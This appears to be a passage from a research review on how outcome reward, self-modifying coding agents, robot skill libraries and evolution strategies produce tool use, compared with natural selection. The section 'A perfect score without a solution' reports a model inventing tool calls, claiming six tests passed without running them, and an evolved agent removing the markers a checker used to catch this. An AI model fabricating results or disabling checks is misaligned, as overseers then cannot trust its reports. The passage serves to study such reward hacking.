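The calculator helped in both rows, but reward training improved the model by 24 points without it and by 21 with it. Most of the gain therefore came from something other than better use of the calculator. The calculator model reached 66.0% when trained with DAPO instead of the simpler method in the table.

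During reward training, the average number of calculator calls rose from just under one per attempt to about one. Xu and Wang take this as a sign that training encourages calls when they help. However, many of the supervised examples ended with a call that only confirmed a correct answer, so the model may have learned to follow that pattern more consistently. In the example they discuss, the model must make 44 from 99, 11, 46 and 48. It finds (99 − 11) / (48 − 46) by itself and only then calls the calculator to check it. Comparing how often the model calls the calculator on problems with easy and difficult arithmetic would show whether it does so selectively.

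Outcome reward can also reduce tool use. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, trained models that could run code and search a collection of Wikipedia text. They compared a reward for the final answer with one that also favoured individual calls after which the model became less uncertain about its next tokens. The second reward was still proportional to the quality of the final answer. These are the results for one 7-billion-weight model:

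| Training | Average accuracy | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 37.2% | 3.98 |
| Examples, then reward for the final answer | 38.9% | 1.97 |
| Examples, then reward that also favours useful calls | 42.4% | 3.99 |

When rewarded only for the final answer, the model made half as many calls and scored slightly higher, so many of the earlier calls were probably unnecessary. Rewarding useful calls raised the score further. But the entire difference between the bottom two rows comes from two mathematics competitions with 30 problems each. On the three larger sets of search questions, the two methods did equally well on average.

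*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit from direct reward. The model received partial credit for choosing the right tool, then for giving the right argument names, then for giving the right values. When only a fully correct call received credit, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 72.2% to 64.8%. However, the call is itself the final result in this training, so the experiment shows the value of partial credit but doesn't test whether a model would learn to make calls as a means to something else.

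### Fewer mistakes with a zoom tool

A model that scores higher with a tool after training may have become better at using the tool or better at the task itself. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured these two effects separately. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, to answer questions about images and gave them a tool for enlarging part of a picture. Only Qwen3-VL had been trained with this tool before its release. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They saved each model at regular intervals during training and tested every saved version with and without the tool.

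The tool can correct an answer that the model would otherwise get wrong, or spoil one that it would otherwise get right. Suppose the test has 100 questions:

| Invented results | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 60 | 75 |
| Corrected with the tool available | 8 | 6 |
| Spoiled with the tool available | 7 | 2 |
| Right with the tool available | 61 | 79 |

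The score with the tool rises by 18 points, but 15 of those points also appear without it. The tool now corrects fewer wrong answers than before, so the other three points come from it making fewer right answers wrong.

Ma and colleagues found much the same pattern. By their measure, changes in performance without the tool made up 70% of the total change for Qwen2.5-VL and 78% for Qwen3-VL. The number of corrections rose early and then levelled off for Qwen2.5-VL, but declined throughout training for Qwen3-VL. Both models spoiled fewer answers as training went on. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to coexist safely with the tool rather than to master it.

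Corrections were bound to become harder as the models improved, because the questions they still got wrong were fewer and more difficult. On questions the models had failed without the tool at the start, tool calls led to correct answers much more often after training. The improvement was small on questions the models still couldn't answer without the tool. This group excludes every question the models had learned to solve unaided, so the small improvement may understate how much better they had become at using the tool.

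The models still had much to learn. Ma and colleagues examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong both before and after training, even with the tool available. It did not call the tool on 271 of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of 100 of these and judged that it should have called the tool on 82. It did call the tool on the remaining 99 of the 370 questions, but it enlarged the wrong area on 52 and enlarged the right area but still answered incorrectly on 37.

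The researchers then compared three kinds of training. The first removed the tool, the second rewarded only correct answers, and the third added a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool. When tested without the tool, models from the first two kinds of training scored almost the same, with 64.4% and 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and 67.8% and 68.1% for Qwen3-VL. Practice with the tool therefore did not cause their general improvement.

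Qwen2.5-VL almost stopped calling the tool after training without it. When rewarded only for correct answers, it kept calling the tool and corrected some answers while spoiling fewer. This is good evidence that reward for success can maintain a tool skill, although the model trained without the tool also had no chance to practise using it. The bonus made Qwen2.5-VL call the tool much more often, and it corrected more answers but also spoiled more. Qwen3-VL changed in much the same way under all three kinds of training.

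GRPO's formula may explain why such a small bonus had such a large effect. Suppose all eight attempts are correct and four use the tool. If only correct answers are rewarded, the model learns nothing from this group. With the bonus, the attempts that use the tool score 1.1 and the others score 1.0. The average is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as in a group with four correct answers and four wrong ones. When the model can already answer a question reliably, the bonus therefore pushes it towards using the tool as strongly as if the tool determined whether the answer was correct.

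### Collapse in tasks with many calls

Enlarging a picture may take only one call. Longer tasks are harder to learn from outcomes, and training can even destroy skills that the model already had. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained two small models on conversations that required several tool calls, such as booking a flight and then retrieving the invoice. These are their average scores at the end of training:

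| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Reward training alone | 0% | 1.5% |
| Supervised examples alone | 16.75% | 20% |
| Supervised examples, then reward training | 17.25% | 0% |
| Reward training alternating with correct solutions to failed tasks | 20% | 23.25% |

The model earned a reward of 1 if it left the system in the right final state and matched a reference path of tool calls, and 0 otherwise. An unusual route to the right state could earn 0, so the experiment shows what can happen when reward is rare, not when it depends only on the final result.

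Success was rare at first. If the smaller model had succeeded in 3.5% of attempts at every task, about three-quarters of its groups of eight attempts would have contained no success. The tasks vary in difficulty, so the real share was probably higher.

The models learned slowly because they rarely succeeded, but Hao and colleagues trace the models' collapse to the special tokens that mark the start of a tool call and the end of a turn. Training made these tokens too likely, so they began to appear in the middle of ordinary replies. Eventually the smaller model would open a tool call and end its turn without writing anything in between.

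The collapsed model kept some of its abilities. On another benchmark, it scored 0% in the format used in training but 24.75% in a different format, close to the untrained model's 26%. Both versions scored 0% on multi-turn tasks in that format. These results support the view that the damage was specific to the training format, but they don't show that the model had learned anything new, because it scored no higher than the untrained model.

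Xu and Wang's calculator model also collapsed under GRPO, after about 30 steps, while their three other methods lasted at least 100. They attribute the collapse to GRPO keeping groups with nearly identical scores and dividing by their tiny standard deviations. Ma and colleagues trained with GRPO for 1,600 updates without a collapse, so rewarding only final results doesn't always cause one. Whether training collapses seems to depend on the number of calls, the quality of the starting model and the update rule.

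The most reliable remedy in the table was to alternate reward training with supervised training on tasks where every attempt had failed. This lets the model learn from tasks that provide no learning signal under GRPO. But the supervised training also shows the model every intermediate step, so the resulting skill no longer comes from outcome reward alone.

In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided supervised training by putting worked examples in the prompt, which made early successes more likely, and gradually removing them. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 49.1% of difficult questions correctly, compared with 41.8% for the best competing method. It learned to search without examples in its prompt, but the reward also directly encouraged searching by deducting points for answers that didn't use the search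 tool.

### Creating skills or selecting them

These experiments can look like evidence that reward training merely selects skills the model already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, defend this view using a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

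1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

On mathematics, programming and visual problems, trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given many. For example, a base model might have a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems in a set of 100, and no chance on the rest. After training, it might have an 80% chance on 60 problems and none on the rest. Its single-attempt score would rise from 8% to 48%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it would solve only 60, while the base model would solve nearly all 80.

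Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning used by the trained models. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could introduce new patterns of reasoning.

Lucky guesses can inflate a base model's score when it has many attempts. If an answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses have about a 23% chance of including it. Programs that must pass a set of tests are much harder to guess, so the programming results are better evidence for the claim.

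The calculator study partly fits the same pattern. DAPO training raised the single-attempt score from 35.8% to 66.0%, but the score with 16 attempts rose only from 73.7% to 76.6%. Most of the gain came from more reliably solving problems that the model could already solve sometimes. Sixteen attempts are too few to show whether the earlier model would overtake the trained one if both were given more.

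But the definition of "already present" must include a limit on the number of attempts. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts even a very weak model would eventually produce every correct solution. A model that would need a billion attempts to solve a problem can't solve it in practice.

Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether training can produce a new combination of known skills. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), their models first learned individual functions, such as f and g, but never the combination f(g(x)). For example, f might reverse a word and g might double each letter, so f(g("cat")) is "ttaacc". Reward training then helped the models learn to combine functions, and they could do so in new settings.

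This is stronger evidence than a rise in single-attempt scores that reward training creates skills, because the researchers controlled what the models had learned about the functions. Unlike the pigeons that pushed a box under the banana, the models needed reward training to become good at combining their skills. In both experiments, though, the agents already had the skills they combined.

*Primitives and Paths* also summarises work on mathematics by Tian Qin and colleagues, who found that reward training mainly made models better at carrying out solutions they already knew how to find. Poor planning held the models back on less familiar problems, a limit the researchers call a "coverage wall". *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), also on mathematics, argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do.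 This is plausible if easier problems provide the first successes, as near targets did for the arm, and each success makes a slightly harder problem solvable.

Selecting better steps can also produce what looks much like a new skill. Suppose a task needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, so it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the whole task 60% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but a tester who made 100 attempts before training would probably have concluded that it couldn't do the task.

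The selection view is therefore convincing for the parts of a skill but much less so for long sequences of those parts. To predict what outcome reward will bring out of a language model, a tester should sample many attempts from the model before training and test the component skills separately, because a reward function based only on correct answers doesn't show what the model can already do.

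## Software agents selected on test scores that write their own tools

The calculator, search engine and zoom tool were ready-made, so the models only had to learn when to call them. Some agents now write their own tools, which makes them the closest current counterpart to an arm that joins two sticks. Such an agent consists of a language model and the code around it, including its prompts and tools. The model's weights stay fixed while the code changes, and several of these systems use test scores to choose which versions to develop further.

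### An archive of coding agents

The best-documented system of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

It began with a single agent built around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The editing tool could only display a whole file or overwrite a whole file. The system then repeated these steps until it had made 80 new agents:

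1. Choose a parent from the archive of existing agents.
2. Give a second model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and a log of a task it failed, and ask for one improvement.
3. Have the parent make that improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on ten programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more.
5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low its score.

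The score matters when the system chooses parents. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has n children that can still edit code, its chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine such children gets a weight of 0.050. One that solves 20% and has no children gets almost the same weight, 0.047. Weak agents therefore remain available as stepping stones, like the varied candidates in the archive of novelty search. On one benchmark, the best agent's lineage included two drops in score.

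### The tools it wrote

The score depends only on the share of tasks solved, so having a better tool does not itself raise an agent's score. But the prompt for o1 called for general improvements, such as "better or new tools usable across any repository". It also included the location of the agent's tools and the format for new ones. o1 was to propose changing an existing tool instead of adding a new one if that would be enough.

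This may be why the best-known result is an improved editor. One change let the agent view selected lines of a file. A later one replaced the overwrite command with one that swaps an exact piece of text for another, but only if that text occurs exactly once. The agent also began to check its own work and try again if it had changed nothing or only test files.

Another agent in the archive received a different fine-grained editor, with separate modes for lines and for pieces of text. It solved 23.3% of its tasks, compared with 40.5% for the agent with the exact-replacement command. Zhang and colleagues use the pair to show how much the implementation matters. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the implementation, because the better agent's parent could already view selected lines and the other agent's parent could not, according to the code changes they print.

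The paper also prints the proposals behind these two editors, apparently with their labels swapped. The proposal that matches the successful editor names the new command and its two parameters, and includes the rule that the text must occur exactly once. The coding agent therefore wrote the tool but didn't have to think of it. Replacing exact text is a common way to edit files, so the idea was probably in both models' training data.

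### Gains, and what happened without the archive

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot sets programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
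| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Polyglot figures come from a sample of tasks. On the whole benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7% and the starting agent 14.2%. Picking the highest of many scores on a small sample favours lucky agents, which probably explains much of the drop from 38%.

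In the third row, the starting agent wrote all the code changes, so improved agents could not improve their successors. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the full system's gain therefore didn't require agents to become better at modifying themselves, though that ability seems to have helped.

The last row is weaker evidence for keeping an archive than it appears, because removing the archive also removed selection by score. Without the archive, the system always continued from its latest working agent, even if that agent was worse than its parent. The fourth row is a fairer comparison, and it suggests that varied parents added about ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.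 A run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000.

The improved code also worked with other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The newer model did no better than the older one in the starting agent, so the starting code was probably limiting both. The designers had kept that code simple on purpose. With the older model, the evolved agent only matched the best openly available agent that people had designed for that model, which scored 51%. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, raising the scores of two Claude models on that benchmark by little more than one point each.

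### A perfect score without a solution

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop Claude from fabricating tool use. When its input grew very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a command and a plausible result without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers hid the checking program from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

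One agent reached the maximum score of 2 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers that the checker used to find imitations, but the model could still invent results. The best agent that hadn't cheated this way scored 1.67. Such cheating was more common when the agents could see the checking program.

The removal may have been tidying up rather than a deliberate trick, in which case it raised the score by accident. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a more structured record, and the agent couldn't see how the checker worked. Either way, the removal is the paper's clearest example of an unrequested change that raised the score.

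### When agents choose what to improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the step in which o1 proposed improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents also rewrite the program that directs the changes. They gave the starting agent its own code, earlier test results and the number of rounds left, and asked it to modify any part of the code. As the paper describes it, the prompt did not single out tools.

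The agents added persistent memory and a way to track the performance of earlier versions. These are better candidates for emergence than the file editor because they help an agent produce better successors but don't directly help it with its current test. The score that decides an agent's chance of becoming a parent doesn't include how its successors perform. However, past results and a countdown of remaining rounds give an agent a fairly strong hint that it should keep records.

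In a simulated peer-review task, agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. The median test score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.710. The starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, and random guessing would get half of the decisions right, so the agents' judgement improved much less than their scores. The median stayed at zero when the program that directs the changes was frozen.

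Zhang and colleagues then moved evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original program for directing changes produced a median improvement of zero over 50 rounds, while programs evolved on the earlier tasks produced substantial gains. This is good evidence that the agents had acquired a general ability to improve code. The paper doesn't claim that such improvement will accelerate or continue without limit.

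*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes another successor besides *Hyperagents*, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This gives credit for abilities such as good record-keeping, which mainly help later generations. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a programming task. Because it writes these tools before the task is scored, they must come mainly from what the model already knows and what it observes during the task.

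### Robots that save their skills

Other agents build up a library of skills without changing their main program. Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, stored what it learned as short programs it could run again. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) distinguishes Voyager from later systems because Voyager could not rewrite the mechanism by which it improved.

*EvoTER* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) applies this approach to robots. The robot's tools for seeing, planning and moving stay fixed. A skill is a written procedure for using them, sometimes with a script that calculates where to move. One language model acts as an explorer that attempts tasks, a diagnoser that studies the records of those attempts and writes or revises skills, and a validator that compares the old skill library with the new one. The system keeps the new library only if the robot completes more whole tasks with it.

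The designers asked the model to write skills but didn't reward it for doing so. After three rounds, the agent's success rate on 50 simulated household tasks was 80.4%, compared with 53.6% for the same agent with an empty library. The gain was largest on a group of tasks with several stages, where the rate rose from 28.75% to 66.25%.

When a task made no progress, the diagnoser could use extra tools that revealed the exact state of the simulation and helped it plan. Zhou and colleagues compared versions with and without these tools on five tasks where success had stayed below 20%. Both versions started from the same library and had the same number of further rounds, and neither had the extra tools in the final test.

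| Information for the diagnoser | Successes in 25 trials | Mean success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary observations and records | 10 | 40% |
| The same, plus the privileged tools | 24 | 96% |

Both versions used the same criterion for keeping a skill, so the 56-point difference came from better information about why attempts had failed. In one task, the diagnoser used the privileged tools to work out why a blender lid was tilted, then wrote two scripts that needed only the robot's camera and depth readings.

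The comparison covers only five tasks, which the researchers chose because progress on them had stalled, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks. The 40% figure also doesn't show what an agent can achieve from the score alone, because even without privileged tools the diagnoser had logs, images and videos of each failure. That is far more than an evolutionary algorithm receives about a failed arm. On a real robot, a person also helped with one skill by suggesting that the agent choose its own reference points for hanging up cups.

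Xie, Chen and colleagues gave robot agents a programming library and let them write their own procedures (*Explore, Execute, Evolve*, 2026). One agent that was unsure of a table's height wrote a program to lower the gripper until it touched the surface. When a session ended, the system asked the agent to review its records and save useful text and code as a skill. The request was again explicit, but here the agent chose what to save.

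In the experiments, skills saved from successful runs mainly made agents faster and more reliable. Anthropic's model Opus 5 eventually solved every simulated task with or without them, but its average time fell from 80.9 to 22.3 minutes when it used them. Skills saved by one model also helped another. Kimi K3 solved 48% of tasks without saved skills and between 80% and 94% with skills from other models. Success with a borrowed skill shows that an agent can follow a procedure, but not that the agent could have discovered that procedure on its own.

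### Requested, scored or neither

Two further systems graded intermediate steps. *SkillEarth* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used demonstrations to extract skills for analysing satellite images. One judge checked the agent's tool calls against a reference sequence, and another graded the final answer. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on practice tasks that a second model had invented. The first model was directly rewarded for calling the right tool with the right arguments, and it did not write any working tools.

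| System | Request for tools or skills | What determined which changes the system built on |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | explicit | test score, through the choice of parents |
| Hyperagents | none specifically; any code could change | test score, through the choice of parents |
| EvoTER | explicit | success on whole tasks |
| Explore, Execute, Evolve | explicit | the agent's own review |
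| SkillEarth | explicit | grades for tool calls and answers |

Instructing an agent to build a tool does not directly reward it for doing so. If two Darwin Gödel Machine agents fail the same tasks, the one with the better editor scores no higher. But the instruction removes the main difficulty in the arm's problem, because the first useful tool no longer has to appear by chance. Selection still has to separate good tools from bad ones, and the archive shows that it does. This is evidence that a coarse score can refine a requested skill, but much weaker evidence that it can produce a skill. The memory and performance tracking in *Hyperagents* come closer to showing that, since the agents had to decide for themselves that these were worth building.

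A direct test would be to rerun the Darwin Gödel Machine after removing every mention of new or better tools from o1's prompt, and count how often agents still wrote them. A stricter version would also withhold the failure logs and the benchmark's private tests, both of which o1 could read when it proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues checked the resulting code by hand and found no sign that agents had memorised the answers. Still, the tests an agent failed give a model much more information about what to build than the score alone would.

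## How selection by fitness differs from training by reward

The Darwin Gödel Machine copies and tests whole agents, while GRPO adjusts the weights of one model. The two procedures can still have the same effect on how common a behaviour is.

Suppose 20% of a population use a tool and leave three offspring each, while the rest leave one. If offspring behave like their parents, tool users make up this share of the next generation:

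(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.6 / 1.4 ≈ 43%

Suppose a single agent picks up a tool in 20% of its attempts, and earns 3 points when it does and 1 point when it doesn't. A training method could multiply the probability of each choice by its reward, then rescale the results so they add up to 1. The agent would then pick up the tool in 43% of its attempts.

### The Price equation

George Price published a general equation for such changes in 1970. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) gives it in this form:

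Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z measures a trait, w is the number of offspring, and a bar marks an average. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. Δz is the difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, so the second term covers changes during transmission.

In the example, z is 1 for tool users and 0 for the rest. The covariance is 0.6 − 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.32, and dividing by 1.4 gives the rise of 23 percentage points. If a tenth of the tool users' offspring did not become tool users, the second term would be −0.04 and the share would reach only 39%.

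Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the Price equation to connect natural selection with gradient descent and many other learning methods. The equation applies so widely because it only rearranges the definition of a change in an average. It describes how a behaviour spreads once some individuals have it and others don't, but it doesn't help predict whether any individual will start using a tool.

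The policy gradient also differs from selection in how it treats rare behaviour. For a simple policy with one adjustable number per action, *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the gradient for action a as

pₐ(Qₐ − v)

where pₐ is the action's probability, Qₐ is its expected return and v is the policy's average return. In biology, the same expression gives the change in a type's share of the population. In the policy gradient, it gives the change in the number behind the probability, which makes rare actions spread more slowly. The table uses the same payoffs of 3 and 1 and a learning rate of 1.

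| Share using the tool before | After one round of selection | After one average policy update |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 32% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.04% |

Selection almost triples the rare behaviour, while the policy update barely changes it. An animal that uses a tool benefits however rare tool users are, but an agent learns about the tool only when it picks one up. A higher learning rate speeds up the change in both rows without removing the rare behaviour's handicap. Some methods, such as the natural policy gradient, remove it by rescaling the update. Under selection, a rare type can still be lost by chance, because an accident can kill the only tool user before it breeds.

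### Traits that spread without helping

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, applied the Price equation to language models. They replaced relative fitness with an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before the update. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each question came with a hint, supposedly from another person, that was right in a fixed share of cases.

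To measure how much the model relied on hints, they gave it the same question with two different wrong hints and compared how often it chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer and when it suggested another. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, while models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time hardly followed them. The Price estimates came within 0.033 of the measured changes, on average over three runs.

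Following a hint that is right 90% of the time helps a weak model score well, so this trait is better described as an unrewarded shortcut that stops working when the hints become unreliable. Soubki and colleagues call it hitchhiking because nobody rewarded agreement with the hint, but that term fits their other biological example better. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails, which presumably did nothing to make them tame.

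The covariance between a skill and fitness in the Price equation is positive whether the skill improves fitness or only accompanies something else that does, so it can't distinguish the two. For example, an arm may pick up more tools as its score improves because the tools help, or because it has learned to sweep more widely and now bumps into them. Replacing the tools with non-working dummies would separate these explanations.

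### One score and random changes

Natural selection scores a whole lifetime rather than assigning credit to the actions within it. If an animal picks up a stick in the morning and eats because of it in the evening, the delay doesn't reduce its fitness unless it affects its survival. Reinforcement learning has to connect the two events, which discounting makes hard when they are far apart. But a single lifetime score rewards useless habits along with useful ones, and only comparisons across many lives can separate them.

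Mutations also occur regardless of whether they would help, whereas a policy gradient calculates which changes to the weights would make the better actions more likely. This is a large advantage when some actions have done better than others, but it disappears when every attempt earns zero. Mutations continue even then, so a population can drift between genotypes of equal fitness, as often happened on the path to EQU.

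Evolution strategies combine random changes with a calculated update. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this version to train all the weights of a language model:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add different small random numbers to the weights of each.
2. Score each copy on the task.
3. Subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Multiply each copy's random numbers by its standardised score, average the results, and add a fraction of that average to the original weights.

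In symbols, the update is

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ

where θ stands for the weights, α for the learning rate, N for the number of copies, εᵢ for the random numbers and Zᵢ for the standardised score. Good copies pull the original model towards them and bad copies push it away. No copy has descendants of its own, so this is less like evolution than its name suggests. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, prove that with small enough random changes the update approaches the ordinary gradient as models grow larger.

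Qiu and colleagues stress that their method, an evolution strategy, needs only one score for a whole answer. But GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the methods differ less in this respect than in where they introduce randomness. GRPO samples each token, so an answer involves hundreds of random choices. In the evolution strategy, each copy of the model always picks its most likely token, and only the change to its weights is random.

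### Which method finds better answers?

Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on Countdown, the arithmetic game that the calculator study used. Their evolution strategy beat PPO and GRPO with all seven models they tried. The smallest model began with an accuracy of 0.1%, which GRPO raised to 0.5% at most and the evolution strategy raised to 14.4%.

This seems to solve the problem of waiting for a first success. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 30 attempts contains a correct answer only about 3% of the time, so GRPO usually has nothing to learn from. Qiu and colleagues suggest that changing the weights can produce a better model for continuing the search.

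A later comparison makes their advantage over GRPO look much less secure. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used Qiu's implementation of the evolution strategy with a different implementation of GRPO. Two of the models appear in both studies:

| Accuracy on Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 16.8% |
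| GRPO, Qiu and colleagues (better of two group sizes) | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| Evolution strategy, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 15.2% |
| GRPO, Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 37.6% |

GRPO improved far more between the studies than the evolution strategy did, which suggests that the original GRPO runs were poor. Abdi and colleagues report peak accuracy, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but GRPO scored higher in seven of their eight comparisons across four tasks. They describe the gaps as three to four points, but the gap in their results for Llama on Countdown is 22 points. Llama started at only 0.4% in Qiu's tests, so GRPO can evidently learn from a low starting rate. Nobody in these studies repeated the test on the smallest model.

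Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found almost no difference between the evolution strategy and GRPO on Countdown with a larger Qwen model of four billion weights. The evolution strategy reached 75.1% after 100 updates and GRPO reached 74.5%. But after the first task, the evolution strategy had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO had.

Most of that movement was probably aimless. Hoy and colleagues show that weights with no effect on the task take a random walk, whose squared length is about

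α²dT / N

for d weights and T updates. With their settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30), four billion weights and 100 updates, this gives a distance of about 87. The measured distance was 87.3. After four tasks in a row, the formula gives 173, and they measured 173.0. The useful part of the change is therefore too small to notice in the total. Biologists see a similar effect in genetic drift, where neutral mutations can accumulate without selection.

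Drift might damage abilities that the new task doesn't use. In experiments by Abdi and colleagues, a model trained on Countdown with the evolution strategy gradually lost about 10% of its performance on an unrelated test of common sense, while performance stayed stable with GRPO. Hoy and colleagues got mixed results. After four tasks, a score for general knowledge had fallen by 3.7 points with the evolution strategy and risen by 0.8 with GRPO, while a score for following instructions had risen by 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fallen by 1.3 with GRPO.

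Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that large weight movements cause forgetting. They found that a small set of the largest weight changes accounts for the gains, and they attribute the forgetting seen earlier to overfitting on small training sets. Their explanation is compatible with the random walk, since billions of tiny changes can add up to a large distance and still have little effect.

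### A population or a single policy

A population can keep several ways of solving a problem, even if some of them are usually worse. Suppose one model solves a puzzle 90% of the time and another solves it 10% of the time. One attempt from each has a 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 91% chance of at least one success. Two attempts from a single model with the same average success rate, 50%, have only a 75% chance. Different models also tend to fail on different puzzles, which can raise the average success rate over many puzzles.

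Ba and colleagues tested whether this variety survives when an evolution strategy reduces the population to one updated model. They trained three models on school mathematics with the evolution strategy and with GRPO, using the same amount of computing for each method. GRPO produced larger average gains with one attempt per problem. The evolution strategy did better on average with 16 or 32 attempts, and in 15 of 18 comparisons GRPO did worse than the untrained model at both numbers of attempts.

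These results extend the finding by Yue and colleagues that reward training can narrow the range of problems a model solves. The narrowing may come from methods like GRPO rather than from training on outcomes in general. A wider range matters for tool skills if unusual solutions lead to better ones. The comparisons on Countdown and school mathematics can't show whether this happens, because none of them tested whether either method makes models better at acquiring an unrewarded tool skill.

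The wider range also takes more computation. According to *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026), standard evolution strategies often need many hours on graphics processors, although they save memory by not computing gradients. Sarkar and colleagues reduced the computation needed to apply the random changes, which sped up training about a hundredfold for large populations of models with billions of weights.

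### Fitness that changes with the neighbours

In nature, the advantage of a tool depends on what others do. If a stick lets an animal reach fruit that others can't, the first few stick users may leave three offspring each. Once most of the population has sticks, the fruit runs out and the advantage can disappear. If a designer instead gives an agent three points for each fruit, the reward per fruit stays the same even if the supply changes.

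Channon and Damper, in *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, distinguish artificial selection, in which a designer writes a fitness function, from natural selection, in which organisms survive and reproduce through their own interactions. They argue that this difference matters for producing new behaviour. They cite an attempt to evolve schooling in simulated fish, after which the researchers concluded that writing a good fitness function could be at least as hard as writing the behaviour by hand.

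Channon and Damper's simulated world, Geb, has no fitness function. Organisms on a 20 × 20 grid can turn, move, kill the organism in front of them or try to mate with it. In every run, the first species to dominate turned in tight circles, trying to kill and mate at the same time. Its members responded to signals from their neighbours, so each one kept the others moving. They mated just before killing, and the offspring usually appeared on the far side of the victim, out of the killer's way. Another species later evolved that could overcome this collective behaviour.

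These organisms did acquire behaviour that no designer had scored. But Channon and Damper also claim that anything new that emerges must come from natural selection, because artificial selection can select only for what its designer specifies. The arms scored only on speed are a counterexample. Some of them used tools to reach distant targets, which shows that a fixed formula can also select for ways of achieving what it scores.

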